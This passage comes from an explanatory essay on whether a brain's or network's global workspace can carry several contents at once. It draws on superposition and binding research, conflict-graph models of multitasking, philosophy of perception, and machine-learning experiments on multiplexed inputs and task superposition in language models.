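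*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the constructions from these two 2024 papers. Hänni and colleagues tolerate small errors and correct them in separate layers, and their network can imitate a circuit about *d*<sup>3/2</sup> wide. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage, and their network can imitate a circuit close to *d*² wide. Both kinds of network correct errors after each step, as they must according to the argument about long chains, but they do so for many contents in parallel.

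These constructions show what suitable weights could do, but it is less clear whether training finds such weights. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to 100 sparse features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended extra term that mixed the features together, and the advantage disappeared without that term.

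*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a more convincing result. Ordinary training penalises the square of each error, so an error of 1 adds 100 times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1. With the fourth power, it adds 10,000 times as much, so ignoring a feature altogether greatly increases the loss. Under this penalty, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. The best comparison network without superposition had a loss about 26 times as high.

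A network may not use a feature even when a researcher can read that feature from it. Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random networks, which have learned nothing, make every pairwise AND readable. Decoding fifty contents from a workspace's broadcast therefore does not establish that all fifty influence the systems that receive it.

### The superposition catastrophe

The main objection to superposition, separate from noise, is that adding feature vectors together doesn't preserve which features belong to which object. Suppose the workspace represents a scene by adding up the vectors for its colors and shapes. A red square and a blue circle then produce the same sum as a red circle and a blue square, because both scenes use the vectors for red, blue, square and circle, and the order of addition makes no difference.

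In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg (1995) illustrates what he calls the "superposition catastrophe" with an example from Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks. A visual system has four neurons, which respond to a triangle, a square, anything in the upper half of the visual field, and anything in the lower half. An output neuron is supposed to detect a square in the upper half, so it fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. But it also fires when a triangle is above a square. People make similar mistakes when they see a display too briefly.

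Adding dimensions reduces noise but does not remove this ambiguity. Both scenes produce the same vector whether it has 4,096 units or four billion, so no reader can tell them apart. The ambiguity also grows quickly with the number of objects. Four shapes and four different colours can be paired in 24 ways, all of which give the same sum.

The methods for computing in superposition don't help either. The AND of red and square is true for both scenes, because each contains something red and something square. A network that reads the sum can compute which features occur in the same broadcast, but it cannot recover which belong to the same object.

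A broadcast containing only red and square can't assign those features to the wrong object, because there is only one object. A defender of one winner might take this as another argument for sending one object at a time. But such a workspace cannot broadcast that the square is above the circle, because that fact involves two objects. Most workspace theorists want a broadcast to carry a coherent scene, and a scene needs binding, which matches features to objects, whether or not it counts as one content.

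### What binding costs

Defenders of superposition can reply that the workspace should add up codes for bound combinations rather than codes for separate features. The simplest way is to give every combination its own direction, so that "red square" is as distinct from "red circle" as from "Tuesday". With 20 colours, 20 shapes, 20 textures and 20 positions, this means 160,000 combinations. The number of units needed stays manageable because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and because each object now adds one vector to the sum instead of four.

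Giving each combination its own direction makes learning and reading harder. Something has to detect each of the 160,000 combinations, and a reader that detects only whether anything is red has to respond to 8,000 different directions. Von der Malsburg objects that a brain cannot create neurons for new combinations on demand. Networks that rely on such neurons need long training and then work in only one context.

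A more flexible method uses tags. Suppose the code for each feature is a random list of *d* entries, each +1 or −1, and the workspace also has a random list of this kind for "object 1" and another for "object 2". It binds red to object 1 by multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The first scene becomes

(object 1 × red) + (object 1 × square) + (object 2 × blue) + (object 2 × circle).

If the square is blue and the circle is red, the sum is different, because the workspace binds blue to object 1 and red to object 2. When the square is red and the circle is blue, a reader finds the colour of object 1 by multiplying the whole sum by the list for object 1. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, this removes the tag from red and square and leaves the other two terms scrambled. After division by *d*, red scores about 1 and blue about 0.

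The tag could equally stand for a role, such as "giver" or "receiver", or for a position. The workspace could also reserve a separate block of units for each position, which prevents crosstalk between objects but strictly limits how many it can hold.

Tags replace ambiguity with noise, which adding dimensions can reduce. Suppose a broadcast in 4,096 units describes ten objects with five features each, so the sum has 50 terms. Without tags, a reader that tests 100,000 candidates wrongly accepts an absent one in about three broadcasts out of ten. With tags, it can test every candidate for each of the ten objects, but these million tests produce about three false positives per broadcast. Increasing *d* from 4,096 to about 5,000 reduces the false positives to about three in every ten broadcasts.

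Tags cause other problems that extra units do not solve. All the readers have to share the same tags. A simple detector for red no longer works, because the product of red and a tag looks almost nothing like red. Some process also has to decide which colour goes with which shape before the workspace can tag them, even if the system doesn't choose between objects.

Tags could also mark incompatible interpretations, such as "if seen from above" and "if seen from below" for the Necker cube. But a broadcast with such tags represents uncertainty between the interpretations instead of blending them, so someone who thinks a broadcast needs a single winner can accept it.

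Von der Malsburg favours using time as the tag. Neurons that represent the same object fire together, within a small fraction of a second, and neurons for another object fire at a different moment. This lets the brain form a new group immediately and without extra neurons, but the groups have to take turns. If each group needed 20 milliseconds, five would fill a tenth of a second, about the length of one broadcast cycle in Baars's account. Measuring activity over the whole cycle would then reveal five contents, even though only one would be active at any moment. Von der Malsburg suggests that the brain may use timing temporarily in new situations and later replace it with faster fixed circuits.

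### Fame without a winner

Daniel Dennett reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. On his multiple drafts model, the brain works on many versions of events in parallel, and no single place or moment determines which one is conscious. He also describes consciousness as graded "fame in the brain", meaning that a content is more conscious the more processes it affects. Schwitzgebel describes the result as "a pandemonium of competing processes" with no single workspace.

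Dennett's claim that fame comes in degrees challenges the view that broadcasts are discrete, whereas the claim that a broadcast can hold a superposition challenges the view that broadcasts are single. Either could be true without the other. A workspace could hold 25 contents that each reach every reader, so all of them are fully famous. A brain could also have only one famous content at a time, and that content could reach just 60% of the readers.

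Schwitzgebel argues that all-or-none ignition into one workspace would explain why experience seems unified and why there seems to be a definite fact about whether a person is conscious of something. If fame comes in degrees, both explanations are in doubt. Besides the illusions that affect speech but not grip, his possible examples of partial fame include posture, which people adjust using many kinds of information they cannot fully report, and fast skilled activity such as sport. A defender of ignition can reply that people sometimes fail to report brief or subtle experiences, so an incomplete report does not prove an incomplete broadcast. Schwitzgebel's examples show that information can spread widely without being fully reportable, but they do not establish how often a single content is partly broadcast.

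Superposition offers one mechanism for graded fame. Suppose ten readers each respond fully or not at all, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three readers respond to a content with a strength of 0.36, and six respond to one with a strength of 0.65, so a content's influence increases by degrees with its strength.

Feedback can turn the same system into one with ignition. Suppose each reader that accepts a content adds 0.05 to the content's strength. A content that starts at 0.17 then ends up with two readers, one that starts at 0.36 with six, and one that starts at 0.65 with all ten. If each reader adds 0.1 instead, the content that starts at 0.17 also reaches all ten, because the first reader raises it above the second threshold, the second reader raises it above the third, and so on. With this stronger feedback, any content that gains one reader gains all ten, and only contents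 that start below 0.1 gain none.

On this view, Dennett and Dehaene could both be describing systems with the same readers and different amounts of feedback. But stronger feedback alone does not make one content shut out another. The contents also have to inhibit each other, as they do in the network Dehaene and Changeux simulated.

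## A third view: the limit lies in using contents, not in broadcasting them

People can talk while they walk, but hardly anyone can plan a grocery list while multiplying large numbers. Psychologists call the first kind of task automatic and the second controlled. Early theories held that people do controlled tasks one at a time because these tasks all need one central mechanism of limited capacity. The same would happen if a workspace could broadcast only one content. From the 1970s, other psychologists argued that tasks interfere only where they use the same parts of the system.

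The neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen and his colleagues developed this second idea into a theory of networks. *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, by Schwemmer, Feng and colleagues, addresses why people can carry out so few controlled tasks at once. According to this work, control makes tasks take turns to prevent crosstalk between them. Applied to the workspace, this explanation supports the third view, that the limit lies in the processes that use a broadcast.

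### The smallest example

Suppose someone sees the word "red" printed in green ink. The broadcast has two contents, the colour of the ink and the word. It also has two readers, speech and pointing, and the person can point to either a green patch or a red one. This makes four possible tasks:

| | Speech | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Say "green" | Point to the green patch |
| Word | Say "red" | Point to the red patch |

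Naming the colour and pointing to the word can interfere with each other even though the two tasks have different inputs and different outputs. Suppose the network has one group of hidden units (units between input and output) for colour and another for the word, and each group connects to both speech and pointing. To name the colour, a control signal boosts the colour group and speech. To point to the word, it boosts the word group and pointing. To do both at once, it has to boost all four, which also activates the other two tasks, saying the word and pointing to the colour. Speech and pointing then each receive both "green" and "red".

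This is the same problem as with the red square and the blue circle. Boosting colour, speech, word and pointing does not record which content goes with which reader, however many units each group has. The settings for "name the colour and point to the word" are therefore identical to those for "point to the colour and read the word aloud".

With separate pathways, the network has four hidden groups, one for each task. The control signal boosts the colour group that leads to speech and the word group that leads to pointing, and both tasks run correctly. The two networks have the same inputs and differ only in the routes from contents to readers.

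### The conflict graph

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) generalise this example in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*. They draw the inputs on one side and the outputs on the other, with a line for each task the network has learned, joining its input to its output. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other, as reading the word aloud does in the example.

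The conflict graph, which Petri and colleagues call the task dependency graph, has a point for each task and a line between any two that conflict. Parallel capacity is the size of the largest set of tasks with no lines between them.

In the example, all six pairs of tasks conflict, so parallel capacity is one. If the person had learned only to name colours and point to words, the capacity would be two. Learning to read aloud as well would reduce it to one. A newly learned skill can therefore make two old skills incompatible, even when the person does not intend to use the new one.

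*Multitasking Capacity* (2018) gives the same condition for communication without interference. Two pairs of people using walkie-talkies on one channel can talk at the same time only if neither listener is within range of the other pair's speaker. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) describes the resulting trade-off, in which the number of tasks that can run together should fall as each part of the network serves more tasks. If every input connects to every output through shared hidden units, the network can run only one task at a time, however many inputs and outputs it has. A network with four inputs, four outputs and separate pathways has 16 tasks and can run four at once.

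Petri and colleagues tested the theory on 480 small trained networks, each of which had learned between 4 and 30 tasks. They recorded each network's activity during each task on its own and counted two tasks as sharing an input or output if the corresponding activity patterns had a correlation above 0.8. They built a conflict graph from these overlaps and used it to predict the network's parallel capacity. The prediction agreed almost perfectly with the largest number of tasks the network could perform together at 90% accuracy.

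Each stimulus had features on four to six dimensions, and the networks still learned to perform any single task accurately. This supports the idea that having several contents present is harmless as long as only one task uses them. But Petri and colleagues had fixed some of the connections so that tasks with the same input would share hidden representations, and they trained the networks on one task at a time. The experiment therefore shows how sharing representations affects performing tasks in parallel, but not that a network free to choose its own representations, or trained on pairs of tasks, would have the same limit.

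Petri and colleagues also calculate that the largest compatible set of tasks grows in proportion to the network's size, but that the number of tasks from a randomly chosen set that can run together grows much more slowly. They conclude that making a network larger does not remove the limit.

That conclusion depends on whether each task conflicts with a fixed number of others or a fixed share of them as the network grows. If each task conflicts with five others, three tasks chosen at random are all compatible roughly 57% of the time in a network with 30 tasks, and 95% of the time in one with 300. A person who wants to do only three things benefits from the larger network, even though three is a smaller fraction of its tasks. If each task instead conflicts with the same share of the others as in the 30-task network, the figure stays at roughly 57% at any size. A brain that keeps reusing the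 same parts for new tasks would be closer to the second case.

### Why networks share representations

Separate pathways allow parallel use, but brains also share representations between tasks, which is usually explained by the fact that sharing speeds up learning. A network that learns to tell red from green to name colours does not have to learn it again to point to them. *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* (Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, 2017) reports a direct trade-off between how fast a network learns and how many tasks it can run in parallel. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trade-off in deep networks.

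Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, work out when sharing is worth it. Their agent has to perform one or more tasks on each trial and earns 1 point for each success. If it uses separate representations, it can do all the tasks at once. If it uses shared representations, it has to do them in turn, and the waiting costs it *C* points on the second task, 2*C* on the third, and so on. An agent that commits to one kind of representation does equally well with either when

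*C* = 2E[α](1 − *r*) / E[α(α − 1)],

where α is the number of tasks on a trial, E stands for the average, and *r* is the expected number of successes per task with separate representations divided by the number with shared ones. Sharing is better when *C* is below this value.

In their simulations, 70% of trials require one task, and 10% each require two, three and four. The formula then reduces to *C* = 1.6(1 − *r*). Suppose shared representations reach 50% accuracy after 200 trials and then soon become almost perfect. If the agent values all rewards equally whenever they arrive, the results are:

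| Total trials | Trials for separate representations to reach 50% | Sharing is better if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 0.07 |

Sharing representations between tasks is better for an agent when separate ones are slow to learn, unless it will perform the tasks for long enough to make up for the slow start. Sagiv and colleagues found that over a large range of settings, their agent chose faster learning even though separate representations would have let it do more in parallel later. This could explain why people perform a new skill in a controlled way at first and automatically with practice.

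The model assumes that sharing speeds up learning and then calculates the consequences, so it is not independent evidence for that assumption. It also has little bearing on tasks that have nothing in common, since sharing would not speed up learning them.

### Does a workspace inherit the limit?

A workspace is a shared format by design, so the diagram has a line from every content to every reader. Under the rules of the conflict graph, every pair of tasks then conflicts and parallel capacity is one. Global access itself would therefore limit the system to one task at a time, even if the broadcast could carry dozens of contents.

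But one of those rules is too strict for a broadcast. Petri and colleagues treat two tasks with the same input as conflicting, whereas a broadcast is meant to give many readers the same content. In the example, someone can say "green" and point to the green patch at the same time. The control signal boosts the colour group and both readers, and each reader receives only green.

If we drop that rule, the four tasks have a parallel capacity of two. The compatible pairs are the two colour tasks and the two word tasks. Any number of readers can act together if they all use the same content, but they have to take turns if they need different contents. This is very close to what a defender of a single winner would expect to observe, so a system that always broadcasts both contents could behave as if it only ever broadcast one.

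The limit depends on a control signal that can select contents and readers but not the connections between them. Such a signal needs 30 switches for 20 contents and 10 readers. A signal that could open each connection separately would need 200, and it could send green to speech and red to pointing without conflict. The contents could still share their representations, so learning about green for one reader would help the others.

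The workspace could also put addresses in the broadcast, using the same multiplication that binds features to objects:

(for speech × green) + (for pointing × red).

Each reader then uses its own address to recover its own content. This is still a broadcast, because speech could look up the word "red" under the other address. But some process has to write the addresses, and if it can handle only one assignment at a time, the limit has moved to that process.

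Training is another way to get around the limit on use. Petri and colleagues point to people who learn to drive or play an instrument, and Ravi and colleagues describe an algorithm that lets an agent manage the trade-off in an unfamiliar environment. Verbeke and Verguts, in *Using top-down modulation to optimally balance shared versus separated task representations*, use control signals to seek a balance. Fischer and Plessow (2015), in *Efficient multitasking*, conclude from studies of people that serial and parallel processing are not mutually exclusive. So a shared workspace makes serial use likely in a system that has not been trained for parallel use, but it does not make serial use unavoidable.

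### Keeping estimates open until action

A similar idea appears in the philosophy of perception. The light that reaches the eyes is usually consistent with several states of the world. For example, a small nearby object and a large distant one can produce the same image. Many neuroscientists therefore think that the visual system represents several hypotheses, each with a probability. But people see one object at one distance. If the visual system does represent probabilities, something has to turn them into a single answer. On the third view, this should happen only when some process needs that answer.

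The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond the 'Bayesian blur'* (2018) that perception is determinate because perceivers are embodied agents who constantly have to act on what they perceive, and action requires a commitment. Nave (2021) develops the argument in *Visual experience in the predictive brain is univocal, but indeterminate*. A brain that discards a nearly equal alternative loses useful information, so Clark thinks it doesn't fully explain single percepts to suppose that the brain only uses probability distributions with one peak, perhaps because it has learned that two objects can't be in the same place.

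Nave restricts this to actions a person could take right now. Someone deciding whether to eat a mouldy apple can reason with a 20% chance of getting ill, and can wait for more evidence. But the right way to throw the apple changes from moment to moment as the body moves, and nobody can "60% throw the apple and 40% eat it". She also distinguishes having one interpretation from noticing every detail. A person may see a brick wall, with no rival interpretation, and still miss a cigar sticking out of it.

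The argument from action, which is also Shanahan's point about the body, shows that a person must choose one action, but not that they must first choose one interpretation. Choosing well can require keeping both interpretations until the moment of choice. Suppose someone at a frozen pond thinks the ice is 90% likely to be thick. Crossing gains 5 points in saved time if the ice is thick and loses 200 if it is thin. The expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 200 = −15.5, so walking round is better. A person who first settles on "thick ice" and then picks the best action for thick ice will cross.

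Clark's view may also be compatible with a single winner. If what a person consciously perceives is what the workspace broadcasts, as workspace theorists believe, then a determinate percept means that the broadcast has settled on one content. Clark would then agree with defenders of one winner about where settling happens, and would be explaining why it is useful. A stricter version of the third view has to say that both interpretations reach the readers and that only the motor system, or another process that needs one answer, chooses between them.

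### Block's objection

The philosopher Ned Block gives a reason to doubt this stricter version in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* (2018). He considers the proposal that the visual system stores a range of hypotheses and samples from it when someone has to answer a question. The proposal's best-known support is an experiment by Vul, Hanus and Kanwisher, who showed people 26 letters at about 15 per second, with one of them circled. People guessed several times which letter was circled, and the experimenters interpreted the guesses as samples from one distribution.

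Block replies that people in this experiment feel they are guessing, which is unlike ordinary vision. The sides of a computer screen look vertical even when nobody has asked about them and the viewer is attending to something else. If the visual system settled on an orientation only in response to a question or a task, the sides should not look definitely vertical beforehand.

Block prefers the view that unconscious representations compete until one is eliminated or they merge. In experiments on monkeys, Nichols and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons that represent different directions of motion. The monkeys perceived an average when the directions differed by less than 140 degrees, but when they differed by more, one direction completely suppressed the other. This is evidence that the competition is settled early, and it fits the idea that a system should combine some inputs and choose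 between others. Block links such competition to the global workspace, although he rejects the workspace as a theory of consciousness and denies that all competition ends at a single stage.

Part of Block's case is weaker. He notes that a vertical grid also activates neurons that prefer a 30-degree tilt, yet the grid doesn't look at all tilted. But those neurons would respond this way even if the visual system were certain that the grid was vertical, just as paper has a reading of −0.5 when only rock is present. Overlapping codes therefore don't show that there were several hypotheses to choose between. Block considers the reply that many neurons together encode one orientation, but objects that nobody has identified the mechanism that combines their responses. Steven Gross defends probabilistic representations in perceptual processing against Block's challenge.

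His screen example is harder to answer. A defender of late settling can reply that some reader is always using the orientation of nearby edges, for example to control balance or eye movements. Nave similarly holds that even a person resting in an armchair is poised to act. That may be true, but if every moment of perception counts as use, no observation could distinguish settling for use from settling before broadcast.

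Block also describes a study by Peters and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients as they judged whether noisy pictures showed faces or houses. The patients' choices depended on how strongly the brain represented each option, but their confidence depended only on how strongly it represented the option they chose. If the process that computes confidence receives a broadcast containing both candidates, it fails to use information that would make confidence more accurate. The result would be simpler to explain if the broadcast contained only the winner, but a process can also receive information without using it.

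### What the third view predicts

The three views differ most clearly when a system has two contents and two readers:

| Situation | One winner | Many contents in superposition | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two incompatible contents, and no process needs to choose | Readers receive one | Readers can recover both | Readers can recover both |
| Two readers need different contents | One has to wait for its content | Both succeed if crosstalk is low | They conflict if they share routes, even though both contents are present |
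| The medium gets more dimensions | Little change | More contents can be used together | Little change if the routes stay the same |
| The system learns a third task that links the first two | No new conflict | No new conflict | The first two tasks can start to conflict |

The last row is the most distinctive. Researchers could train a network on colour naming and word pointing until it can do both at once, then train it to read words aloud and test it on the original pair again. Only the third view gives a reason to expect the new connection to make the network worse at the original pair. Researchers would also have to train a control network on an unrelated task, since any further training might make a network forget how to do the original pair.

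Evidence that similar tasks interfere more is less decisive. *Is multitasking efficient?*, published in 2026, describes conflict between tasks as especially likely when they share dimensions or draw on the same resources. This fits the third view, but someone who defends a single winner can accept it too, and add that even tasks with nothing in common must take turns when both need the workspace. If two such tasks run together without interference, the defender can say that at least one had become automatic and no longer used the workspace. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that both tasks use it, such as whether people can report the contents of each while performing them. The same problem affects the psychological refractory period, the delay in people's second response when two tasks come close together, since either a busy workspace or a shared route could cause it.

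Studying the effects of practice could help tell these explanations apart. If tasks interfere because they share representations, then practising them together should make their activity patterns more distinct, and performance should improve most on the pairs whose patterns separate most. Petri and colleagues suggest that researchers could build a conflict graph for the brain from scans of people doing one task at a time. Researchers could use such a graph to predict which pairs of tasks will interfere before anyone tries them together.

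## Can readers use a blend without mixing up its parts?

Calculations show that one vector can carry dozens of contents, but not that trained networks can read such a vector. Since 2022, researchers have built networks that do, mostly to save computing time. We can use their experiments to test the case for superposition because, in each one, a single shared vector has to be read in several ways.

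A network reading a blend may only have to keep the contents apart, for example to name the digit in each of four pictures. Or it may have to use them together, for example to work out whether two of the pictures show the same digit. A workspace has to do both, but most of the successful experiments test only the first.

### Many inputs in one vector

In 2022, Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues, in *DataMUX*, trained networks to process up to 40 inputs in a vector the size of a single input. Their method has three steps:

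1. Assign a fixed random transformation to each slot, such as multiplying the input entry by entry by a random vector.
2. Transform the input in each slot and average the results into one vector.
3. Pass this vector through the network once, then use a further layer to recover a separate result for each slot.

The transformation acts as the slot's address, like the tags for "object 1" and "object 2" that bind features to objects. When Murahari and colleagues left it out, accuracy at recognising *N* handwritten digits at once fell roughly as 1/*N*. A network given the plain average of a 3 and a 7 may detect both digits, but it cannot determine which came first. With random rotations as addresses, a simple network was about 78% accurate on eight images, compared with about 95% on one.

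Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did better. A 12-layer transformer recovered the words of 20 superposed sentences almost perfectly. With 40 sentences, it was about 2 percentage points worse than an ordinary transformer at judging whether each was positive or negative. The loss is less clear on MNLI, a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another. The abstract gives a loss of under 4 points with 40 inputs, but the results section gives 10% to 15%.

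Murahari and colleagues also combined each of ten inputs with 30 different sets of other inputs. The 30 vectors they recovered for each input formed a cluster, which suggests that the other inputs caused little interference. But in blends of 40 inputs, accuracy varied by about 10 points depending on which slot an input occupied.

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, used a similar method for images. They also trained the layers to roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so that images that start out nearly at right angles stay that way. Their accuracy in per cent was:

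| Image set | Ordinary network, one image | New network, one image | Two images | Four images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 81.6 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 78.4 |

Later results with more images show a larger loss. In *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), going from two images to eight reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 93.1% on an easier image set, more than doubling the error rate, and from 81.3% to 71.2% on CIFAR-100.

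One of Menet and colleagues' networks also allows a direct comparison between a blend and a single winner. Its four slots can process four different images, or four copies of one image whose results are then averaged. Using all four slots for one image raised accuracy from 95.4% to 97.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.2% to 82.5% on CIFAR-100, but left the other three images unprocessed. That is worthwhile if one answer matters far more than the others, but not if the system has to monitor all four images.

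Networks generally have to learn to read such mixtures. Murahari and colleagues' transformers failed to train properly unless they first learned to recover the original words. According to *RevMUX* (2024), earlier methods for language models typically trained the whole model jointly. *RevMUX* instead keeps the model fixed and adds trainable adapters. If brains are similar, a reader that has only received one content at a time may fail to read a blend, even one that preserves all the information.

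In all these tests, the correct answer for each input depended on that input alone. The networks had to keep the inputs apart but never had to compare or combine them.

### Keeping the parts of each content together

A network also has to relate the parts of each sentence to one another. Transformers do this with attention, which scores the positions in a text for relevance and copies information mainly from those with high scores. Two superposed sentences can share these scores even if they have separate addresses.

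Suppose the network should copy from position 2 in one sentence and position 5 in the other. If it adds the two sets of scores, both positions get the same weight. Each sentence then receives half its information from the right position and half from the wrong one. A later layer can separate the two sentences perfectly, but each will still contain information from the wrong position.

Murahari and colleagues derived this averaging and suggested that it might help networks generalise. They also noted that a network could avoid it if each of the attention mechanisms in a transformer layer, called heads, specialised in one sentence. The sentences would then have separate routes through the network, like the separate pathways that let a network perform several tasks at once.

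Menet and colleagues tested the problem with two short tasks. In associative recall, a network sees a list of pairs, such as letters with numbers, and has to give the number that goes with a particular letter. In the induction task, it has to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and give the symbol that followed it. They compared DataMUX with their own transformer, MIMOFormer, which keeps the attention scores of different sequences almost separate:

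| Network | Sequences at once | Associative recall | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 | 98.5% | 100% |
| Performer, on which MIMOFormer builds | 1 | 96.3% | 31.6% |
| Transformer with blended attention scores | 2 | 20.0% | 6.1% |
| MIMOFormer | 2 | 96.5% | 99.4% |

The model only had to keep the sequences apart, but it had to use the parts of each sequence together. DataMUX failed at this with just two sequences, although it could process 40 sentences on easier tests. Menet and colleagues argue that those tests did not need attention. This fits Murahari and colleagues' finding that reducing the attention heads from 12 to two made little difference.

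These results call for caution because Menet and colleagues ran the comparison with DataMUX themselves and had an interest in its result. The Performer's low induction score also varied enormously between runs, which suggests that training on this task can be unstable. But blended attention scores would explain why DataMUX did so badly on both tasks.

MIMOFormer separates its blended sequences after every layer and superposes them again in the next. Menet and colleagues also tried doing more of each layer's computation in superposition, beyond attention. With four inputs, average accuracy on five long-sequence tests was 60.0% for the ordinary Performer, 54.8% when only attention used superposition, and 45.0% when the further computation did too. In the last case, accuracy at judging whether a path connects two points fell to 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

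Their mathematical guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. It depends on d/(n − 1)², where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs, so going from two inputs to four requires nine times as many dimensions for the same guarantee. Real networks may need fewer, since this is a bound on the worst that is likely to happen.

### Several tasks from one prompt

Ordinary language models can also work on several answers at once, without special training. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. One prompt contained 80 additions in random order, 20 each with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish, and ended with "91 + 83". Llama-3 70B, a language model from Meta, gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22, a total of 0.98.

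These probabilities could reflect only doubt about which task to perform. Xiong and colleagues describe the output in roughly this way, as a sum of each task's answer weighted by how likely that task is. But a model can give high probability to four correct answers only if it has worked out all four. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model computed several answers in parallel, whether or not it represented them as alternatives.

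In the addition example, the model only has to calculate 174 once and express it in four ways. Another prompt gives stronger evidence for this because its tasks have three different answers: the first of two numbers, the second, or their sum. Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B gave very little probability to anything else. They did worse when the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word in upper or lower case, and gave almost no probability to the last letter. In all these prompts, the models only had to keep the answers separate.

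Xiong and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch to copy one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt used only one position, such as the second or the sixth. When a prompt mixed examples of these two positions equally, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. So a model can handle a mixture of tasks without training on one, unlike the transformers that had to learn to read superposed sentences. One likely reason is that the answers are different characters, so each already has its own place in the output.

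Xiong and colleagues looked inside the model using task vectors, which are patterns of activity that encode the task in a prompt. In Llama-3 8B, a smaller model of the same family, the vector for a mixed prompt lay roughly between the vectors for the separate tasks. They then inserted weighted averages of two task vectors into the model. When they blended the vectors for "copy the first number" and "copy the second number", the model assigned probability to both numbers.

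This model turned an average of two instructions into two separate answers, so readers do not always average a blend. However, inserting the averages produced more irrelevant answers than using a mixed prompt. When Xiong and colleagues blended translation into German with translation into Italian, irrelevant answers took up a large share of the probability, although the two correct answers usually remained the most likely.

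Larger models were generally better at this. Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on prompts that mixed six tasks, such as doubling a number, squaring it or adding one. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among each model's six most likely outputs. This number usually rose with size, and the larger models' probabilities also matched the mix of examples more closely. Larger models differ in more than the number of dimensions, so the experiment does not show that reduced crosstalk caused the improvement.

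Xiong and colleagues also proved that a seven-layer transformer with *K* heads per layer can perform *K* tasks in superposition. Different heads carry out different tasks, and the model then weights the results by how often each task appears in the examples. The proof shows that such a transformer is possible, but not that training produces one. Because the construction gives each task its own route, it also does not show that one shared route could perform all the tasks.

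After the models write their first token (a word or part of a word), they tend to continue with only one task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". If a model begins its answer to 91 + 83 in French, for example, it then reads that first word as part of its text, and an answer in numerals no longer fits. The model had several answers available until it had to write one, as the third view predicts. But the choice then affects all its later processing, so a limit that begins in one reader can spread to the rest of the system.

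*Superposed Decoding* (Shen et al., 2024) tries to avoid this collapse. Xiong and colleagues describe the method as feeding a model superposed vectors for several tokens and generating several streams of text in a single pass. The streams are alternative continuations, so the method only has to keep them apart. A plain sum of the latest tokens does not record which token belongs to which stream, so the method needs another way to track this.

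### Workspaces that connect images and words

Some researchers have built networks with an explicit global workspace. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) proposed connecting specialised networks through a shared space that translates between their codes. The space would have about as many dimensions as one network's code, or somewhat more, but far fewer than all the codes combined. They argue this bottleneck would force inputs to compete for attention.

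Several sparse inputs may fit into a much smaller space, so a bottleneck's limited number of dimensions does not by itself force inputs to compete. Inputs would have to compete if their codes were dense or if the readers could not separate them.

VanRullen and Kanai's design also separates receiving a content from using it. The workspace keeps an internal copy of each specialised network's code and translates every broadcast into all the copies. A network uses the broadcast only if it is connected to its copy at that moment. A content can therefore be available in a form suited to speech without causing the system to speak. This fits the third view, although the design also selects contents before broadcast.

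Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a version for images and text. It encodes both into one shared space and can decode either from it. They trained it to meet two main conditions:

- An image and its caption should have the same vector in the shared space, and a different vector from other images and captions.
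- Decoding that vector should give back the original image or text.

If an image has the same vector as its caption, and the text decoder can recover the caption from that vector, the system can turn the image into text. The full training also included translation between images and text in both directions, and round trips from one format to the other and back. The network needed four to seven times fewer matched pairs of images and captions than a fully supervised one.

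This kind of fusion gives two formats a common code without blending two contents. A picture of a red square and the words "red square" are meant to produce the same vector, so there is nothing to keep apart. Devillers and colleagues also left out competition between inputs, because only one format occupies their workspace at a time. To test a blend, they would have to combine a picture of a red square with the words "blue circle" and check whether readers could recover both. The network's training does not prepare it for this, so its success is not evidence for or against a single winner.

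### When contents share an address

The experiments mostly support the idea that readers can keep a blend's parts separate when each content has its own address, but mix them up when similar contents share one. The clearest evidence comes from the handwritten-digit test, where accuracy fell roughly as 1/*N* without addresses and much more slowly with them. But the failures on associative recall show that addressing the input is not enough, because every later step that relates one part of a content to another must also use the address.

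*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes a more recent blend without addresses. For part of a language model's training, the method averages the vectors of several neighbouring tokens and has the model predict which tokens come next as a group. The average of "dog", "bites" and "man" does not record who bit whom. A model trained only this way produces nonsense, because its output mixes the probabilities of several upcoming tokens, so the method then returns to ordinary training. Using the parts of a blend together works for predicting a group of words but not for writing a sentence.

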